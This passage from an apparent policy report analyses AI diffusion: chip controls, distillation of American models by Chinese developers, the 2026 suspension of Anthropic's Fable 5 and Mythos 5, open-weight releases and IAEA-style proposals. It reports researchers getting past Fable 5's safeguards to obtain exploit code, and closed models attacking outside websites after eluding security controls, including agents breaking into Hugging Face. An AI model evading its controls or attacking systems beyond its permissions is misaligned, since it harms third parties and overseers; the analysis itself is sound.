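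Outsiders with little compute may also benefit less from new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stop improving for anyone whose compute stays fixed. Research reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If this continues, chip controls would also slow outsiders' research and leave them more dependent on methods that others publish.

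*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that the gap will eventually close anyway. It argues that each further increase in compute improves a model less, so developers who expand their compute exponentially faster than everyone else will end up with little advantage. The paper measures a model's performance by how well it predicts text. Small improvements in prediction may still produce large differences in useful abilities, although the paper offers evidence that prediction and useful abilities are related.

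So far the gap has neither closed nor clearly widened. Lambert judged in February 2026 that open-weight models had stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, although he would have expected the American companies' far greater resources to increase their lead. This is consistent with the calculation above, because the followers' compute has also grown and many of them have used distillation.

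### Secrecy about methods

American developers have tried to slow the spread of methods by publishing less. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 2019 account of GPT-2, which detailed the model's design, data and training, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which gave almost none of this information. They write that methods now spread from the leading companies mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

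Unpublished methods could be valuable. The "Secret Sauce" paper finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability differs by up to 61 times because of technology specific to each developer. The method behind such an advantage is at least partly excludable while it stays secret, unlike the published algorithms whose excludability Sastry and colleagues graded as low. But the paper also finds that efficiency varies considerably among models from the same company, so some of the differences may come from trial and error that the company could not reliably repeat.

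Secrecy at American companies does not prevent a Chinese company from publishing something equivalent, as DeepSeek did with V3. According to Lambert, Chinese laboratories share ideas deliberately, while Silicon Valley employees informally trade technical secrets with friends at other companies. An agreement could slow the spread of methods only if every developer capable of finding them joined and agreed to keep them private. The United States failed to achieve this with cryptography in the 1970s, even though most of the researchers it wanted to restrain worked at American universities.

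## Closed models offered only as an online service

A developer whose methods leak to rivals can still keep its finished model to itself. Customers of a closed model send text to machines run by the developer, or by a cloud company such as Amazon, and get text back. A closed model is the most excludable form of AI because whoever runs the machines can refuse service to a customer at any time, while a chip seller cannot take back a chip it has delivered. In June 2026 the United States government used this power to refuse service against two models from the American company Anthropic.

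### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

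Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later reported, after testing other models, that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the capability that caused the alarm was still available in other models after the order took Fable 5 off the market.

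American organisations regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

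In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of misuse. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to offer its new model GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI did so without a public order.

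The episode showed that a provider can cut off access to its service very quickly. It can also control precisely who has access when it knows its customers, as Anthropic did when it restored Mythos 5 to named organisations. Exclusion was crude for the general public, because an account does not reliably identify its user. Foreign developers exploit the same weakness when they use false accounts to copy a model's abilities.

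### How distillation works

In distillation, the model in training is called the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from is the teacher. The simplest form has four steps:

1. The student's developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and writes many tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code in them to see whether it works.
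4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

The last step resembles ordinary language-model training, with the teacher's text in place of text from the web. If x is a task and y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>),

where q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student thus becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did, and if the tasks are varied enough it also improves on similar tasks it has not seen.

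Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, distinguished distilling a model through an online service from the original distillation technique, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In the original technique, the student model could learn from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer. Customers of an online service usually see only the text, so a distiller gets less information from each answer and needs more answers.

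A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a problem many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that this method is most useful for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as translating a whole program into another programming language. A strong model can also remove errors from the distiller's existing training data.

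Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights, so the distiller still has to build a capable student by other means. It works best for skills that the distiller can elicit with suitable tasks. Safeguards do not automatically transfer either, since a student trained on useful answers about software may not learn when to refuse. The distiller can copy only what the provider lets customers use, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

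Many American developers hide their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer, because a student model can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Distillers try to get around this by asking the original model to write out reasoning for an answer it has already given.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

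Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

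The table gives Anthropic's count of exchanges for each developer. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and the last column divides those tokens among the developers in proportion to their exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, if exchanges were equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically "safe" answers | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
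| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 120 to 330 billion |

A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to teach R1 by example. CNAS overstates the difference when it argues that even a third would exceed that data by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek's own share of the total was probably less than 6.4 billion tokens. Based on these figures, MiniMax and Moonshot appear to have used Claude heavily, but DeepSeek does not.

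DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the developer behind it. All these counts exclude activity the companies did not detect.

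Even the upper estimate of 400 billion tokens is less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training. It could, however, supply much of the later training that teaches a model to reason, write software and use tools.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extraction at scale also requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. Training a model of V3's size once on 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or about 30 H100s running for 90 days, and chip controls could not prevent that. The controls have more effect on the pre-training that comes first, and on training in which the teacher grades the student's answers, which uses more compute because the student must generate many attempts.

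### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further than Anthropic, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes their judgement that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

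On 20 November, two House committees published a report on Chinese models, the result of an inquiry that began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), available on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, concludes that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees consulted American developers, held classified briefings and drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion does not independently confirm the advisory. They also found that American firms were helping to supply Chinese developers with training data, a source of progress that would remain even if distillation stopped.

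DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed reported them in February. By late November, several leading Chinese laboratories had denied that distillation explained their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

Outsiders cannot directly measure how much distillation improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation of software and science skills could explain this pattern, but developers with little compute would also concentrate on those skills because customers pay for them.

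CNAS also argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly invest so much in distillation if it did not work. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it accounts for most of China's progress. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation was one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute. They also put much of their research into efficiency, for example by making models that run with 4-bit numbers.

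Distillation has probably shortened China's lag, but by an unknown amount. DeepSeek's published methods save compute wherever its training data came from, so distillation cannot explain all of China's efficiency. But 80,000 Hours may be right that distillation explains why Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's chip supply.

### Defences against distillation

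A single request from a distiller can look like ordinary work, so Anthropic searches for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. In February it said it was also tightening checks on accounts for education, research and start-ups, sharing warning signs with other companies, and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

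A distiller can spread its requests among several companies so that none of them sees the whole pattern. Cloud companies that also sell access to American models make this easier. Amazon, for instance, promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers. Better detection would mean weakening such promises, which matter to many legitimate customers.

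Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that DeepSeek was struggling with them and with hidden chains of thought. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to these defences, because the United States also restricted chip rental in November.

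The defences also have to stop nearly every distiller, because if one Chinese developer succeeds and releases its model's weights, others can distil that model without using an American company's service.

### Theft of the weights

An intruder who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, takes up about 670 gigabytes and fits on a single hard drive. The thief still needs chips to run the model but does not need to train a student model, and the developer can no longer cut off access.

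*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights, including hacking, bribing employees and breaking into buildings, and proposed five levels of security. The highest was meant to resist most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND did not think developers could reach it without years of work and government help. American companies have since invested heavily in protecting their weights, according to CNAS, but distillation bypasses this protection because it uses only the model's answers.

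### Why exclusion encourages substitutes

The June order also cut off America's allies. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), the European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a threat. But a Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026) that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns as well as offering benefits for defence.

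On 24 June Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, warned that the restrictions could make Europe more defensive about depending on the United States. He said they fed a fear that outsiders could have critical technology "switched on and off" (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). European experts surveyed by The Decoder disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

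Building a substitute would be slow because Europe lacks large data centres, the electricity to run them and developers close to the frontier. Contracts are quicker, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June because the company had to obey the US government. Europe would need a commitment from that government, and the Commerce Department has kept its power to reimpose the controls.

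Open models are a cheaper option for businesses. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that they might need open models they could own, because the government had no settled process for approving frontier models and could have one withdrawn with almost no notice. A company that follows this advice gets a model that no provider can switch off, but gives up some performance.

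A government that repeatedly uses its control over closed models weakens that control. Each suspension gives foreign customers another reason to find a substitute, and customers who have one lose less in the next suspension. Clear rules would reduce the problem, because customers who know how to keep their access have less reason to leave. The June order gave them no such assurance, since the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail and foreign customers could do nothing to meet a condition based on nationality.

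## Chinese open-weight models in 2026

A company that wants a model no provider can switch off will probably use a Chinese one, because the leading American developers don't publish the weights of their best models. Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 came close to the frontier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, a smaller model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

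Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for web interface code, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The results that K3's developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K3* are more mixed. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, where Fable 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, compared with Fable 5's 53.3. Moonshot also acknowledges that Fable 5's score on one set of long programming tasks may be too low because the model switched to a fallback on 35% of them.

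### Why a release is final

When Moonshot published K3's weights, it gave up the power to cut off users, which Anthropic had used in June. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Moonshot can delete the file from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

Users also adapt models, rename them and build them into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compared this with the Huawei equipment that American carriers had to remove from their networks. Inspectors can physically locate network equipment, but vendors need not disclose that a product is built on a Chinese model, so a business willing to remove the model may not know it is using one.

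A developer can attach conditions to a release, but they bind only people who are willing to obey or whom the developer can sue. Under K3's main condition, described in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing this, because large hosting companies advertise their services and have assets to lose. It would have no such leverage over a criminal group that broke a rule against hacking. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used its models. Built-in refusals are no more reliable, because people who have the weights can remove them.

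### The cost of copying and running K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format, and a byte is 8 bits, so the file takes up about

2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can copy this in about three hours. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, but still fits on one hard drive. The difference is probably due to extra data that the format needs and parts of the model that use longer numbers.

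Running the model is more expensive. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the chips must hold all of them in memory to answer at a useful speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.4 terabytes need at least 18 chips. The full download needs 20, and the chips must also have room for the text they are processing, so an operator might use three servers with eight chips each. At $2 an hour per chip, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, those 24 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day.

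GLM-5.3 is easier to run. It has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, the parameters would fit on five 80-gigabyte chips. Some smaller open models run on a single gaming card.

One copy can serve only a limited number of users, because chips are rivalrous. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with spare chips meet some of that demand, and seven of them offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

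Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of K3 an outsider runs, but they can hardly stop an outsider from running one. The new American rental rule applies only above about 760 H100s, some 30 times as many as one copy needs. The controls still have some value against harms that need many copies, such as automated hacking on a very large scale, but they offer little protection when one copy is enough, for example to help design a pathogen.

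### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 it calculated that, since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed models' scores, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline figure was three months. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. Epoch AI also compared countries, using data up to December 2025, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

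Government evaluators have measured the lag in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, and to a model from December 2025 overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills.

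| Measurement | Models compared | When a model counts as having caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed, since 2023 | The difference in scores is not statistically significant | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | The open model scores higher in at least 5% of resampled results | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, stricter test | The same | The open model's best estimate is higher | 6 months |
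| Epoch AI, by country | Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | The scores are within one point | 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | Performance is similar | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | The closed frontier had the same score | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so by the best estimates K2.6 was five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so the more lenient rule probably counts K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps with later models, which shortens the lag. Changing this rule alone moved the May average from four months to six.

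The measured lag also depends on which models are compared. The October 2025 comparison included American open models, and in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time. Chinese models were much further behind then. The first to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. The timing of a comparison has a smaller effect. The lag is shortest when an open model comes out, then grows every day until the next open release.

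Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers have tuned them more aggressively for public tests. The index also leaves out models that lack enough public results, and leading American companies do not always release their best models. If a capability first appears in an unreleased model, the delay before it reaches a downloadable one is longer than any of these measurements show.

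The longest recent estimate, from Tom's Hardware, is up to about nine months. It is a forecast that depends on American defences against distillation, and testing it will take several more Chinese releases.

The lag has stayed short even though Chinese developers use much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The model scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI released six months earlier and trained with an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and distillation may explain part of the difference in compute. But about 1,900 H100s could complete a training run the size of K2.5's in 90 days, and smugglers have brought far more chips than that into China.

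### What GLM-5.3 can do in computer security

Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launching the model because of the risk of cyberattacks. In Zhipu's own tests, the model ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits for real software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu also claimed its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

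An American developer reached a similar conclusion in September, finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Withholding it therefore gave defenders about half a year before anyone could download a comparable model.

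Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before every user has received the update. In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working exploits. The model succeeded for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Sending out updates faster would reduce the danger, because the developers had already repaired these flaws. The test did not measure how well the model finds unknown flaws. But $1,000 is a small expense for a criminal group, and Zhipu cannot cut off a group that runs its own copy.

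Attackers already use open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. We can't tell from either case how much the attackers could have done without the model. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic also attacked outside websites in 2026 after eluding security controls, but those companies, unlike the developer of an open model, could stop their own models.

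### A few developers decide what to release

Millions of people can copy published weights, but only a handful of companies can train models near the frontier, and most of those that release their weights are Chinese. A government that controls these companies can keep a model excludable by preventing its release, which is much easier than controlling the copies afterwards. Encryption software had no such bottleneck, since a single programmer could write PGP.

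*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from K3 and other recent models unacceptable. He notes that American and British government evaluators had rated top Chinese models' cyber abilities as significantly behind. He also doubts that officials fear dissidents using AI, since they already monitor the Chinese internet closely and running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware.

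Open release also benefits China. It attracts investment, talent and foreign users, lets other companies supply the computing power that Chinese developers lack, and gives Chinese chipmakers strong models to optimise for. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) calls open release a deliberate response to a compute deficit that leading Chinese AI founders put at roughly two years.

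On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as a commitment to open weights whatever the risks, because Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The Chinese phrase for open source and openness also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

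Officials had begun to discuss restrictions before the speech. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts a 7 July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the options went as far as a ban on public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered policy taking shape, under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

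In October the Commerce Ministry published draft rules that would ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The rules could also limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading," according to Ding and Anderson's report for Bloomberg. A developer that posts weights on a public website makes them available in every country, so an export ban on a model would in practice prevent its open release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

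Chinese developers have already changed what they release. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the draft rules. Alibaba, at least, may also have had a commercial motive, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone who uses the model.

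Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is a weaker safeguard than withholding the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that filtering the data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk. Anyone who downloads the model can still teach it some of what its developer left out if they have suitable data and computing power.

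The draft rules cannot affect K3 or GLM-5.3, which anyone can still copy. They could slow the arrival of more capable successors, but only if every developer able to build one complies. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to release, another can release a similar one with minimal testing. For example, if Alibaba and Moonshot withhold their models but Zhipu does not, outsiders can still get Zhipu's.

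### The case for open weights

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and many have no AI chips for rent within their borders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centres, including 30 where these offer AI chips. Open weights let a government or company adapt a model to its own language and laws, and keep its data on its own machines. After the American export order in June, Zhipu marketed GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Qwen. Both releases came within two days of the order, so it could have influenced their marketing but hardly the models' development, although Lawfare treats the releases as responses to it.

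Gomes also argues that restrictions may move risky activity instead of reducing it, because users who lose access to open models may turn to informal channels or to foreign providers with less oversight. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is reasonable evidence that people evade restrictions on ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because an employee who secretly uses a chatbot is not looking for help with a weapon. Restricting only the few most dangerous models would also leave most users with plenty of alternatives.

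Gomes would instead build safeguards into the chips that run the models. The safeguards would have to cover very small installations, since two dozen chips are enough to run K3. Existing chips would remain in use without the safeguards.

Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the model library used GLM-5.2 to protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the same article considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's result about unshipped Firefox updates matters because the advantage goes to whichever side acts faster.

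There is little direct evidence about the economic value of open AI models, so Özcan and colleagues infer it from studies of open science and open-source software. One of these studies predicts that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They propose that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows they can control its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models, rather than a general ban. This would still allow most open models, but it depends on tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release.

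### The American debate

The United States has so far not applied its controls to published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of closed models' weights but exempted published weights, much as the Wassenaar Arrangement had exempted public-domain encryption software. The government's reason, quoted in the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks". The White House's newer voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open models either.

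K3 revived the question of whether to ban open weights. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published a joint letter against a ban. They also rejected the charge that Moonshot had built its model from stolen material, and asked policymakers to distinguish distillation from unlawful copying. OpenAI signed a few days later, although its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". Many of the signatories, most obviously Nvidia, profit when other companies run open models.

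Critics of Chinese models worry about dependence as well as misuse. The House committees found that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The committees fear that Chinese developers will later raise prices or restrict access, and they want the United States to build an alternative and find out which models its businesses run. CNAS (2026) adds that government testers found weak safeguards in Chinese models, including a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Mark Jamison (2026) concludes from Beijing's plans that Washington should spread the technology so widely that other countries come to rely on it, rather than restrict it.

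These proposals would reduce dependence on Chinese models more than they would reduce misuse. If Congress banned American businesses from using Chinese weights, the attackers who used DeepSeek's model in 14 countries could still use it. An American open-weight alternative would give businesses a safer supplier, but it would also be another capable model that no one could recall after release. Export controls on open models would be porous, as Just Security argues, since they are meant to keep particular people from getting information that is public.

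The United States would need Beijing's cooperation to stop the next open-weight release from China, and Beijing may have its own reasons to act. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that some are too dangerous to release (*China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, 2026).

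## Proposals for an IAEA-style agency for AI

If the United States and China agreed to hold back dangerous models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Since 2023, companies, researchers and political leaders have proposed an international agency to provide that proof, usually based on the IAEA. Belfield lists the Pope and the UN Secretary-General among the early supporters. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" covers very different plans. In the mildest, auditors would check a few leading developers. In the strictest, inspectors would monitor nearly all the world's AI chips, governments would ban much AI research, and members could act against countries that refused to join.

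### A state that stays outside

To compare what these plans could do about non-participants, suppose an agreement takes effect in 2027 and one state refuses to sign. That state has already downloaded Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and its engineers have read the published papers on training methods. It also owns 5,000 H100s, slightly more than the largest order by a single broker in Epoch AI's smuggling study.

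At 24 chips a copy, this state could run about 200 copies of K3 at once. It could remove the model's refusals and train it further on material it chose. It could also complete a new training run of about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 19 months. The state could not keep up with the leading companies, but it would not need to if it wanted K3 for hacking or weapons research.

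### Audits of the leading developers

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how they deployed their models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily before governments made them binding. Developers of less capable models, including open-source projects, would be exempt.

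Altman renewed the call in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world may need "something like an IAEA", able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. He thought early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. He warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

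OpenAI's 2023 proposal set out no penalty for a state that refused to take part, so the agency would do nothing about the outsider with 5,000 chips. The agency might also consider the outsider's training run too small to inspect. Belfield says 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and the outsider's 90-day run is about a sixth of that.

Auditing the leading companies would still be worthwhile. If Altman is right about the timing, the first superintelligence will almost certainly come from a company that such an agency would audit, rather than from a cluster of 5,000 chips. But his forecast leaves very little time to build the agency. Belfield points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, 13 years after the agency's founding.

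### Certificates for states

In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization. Each state would license and supervise its own developers of civilian AI, and the organisation would certify the states whose supervision met a common standard. They modelled it on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' defences against money laundering.

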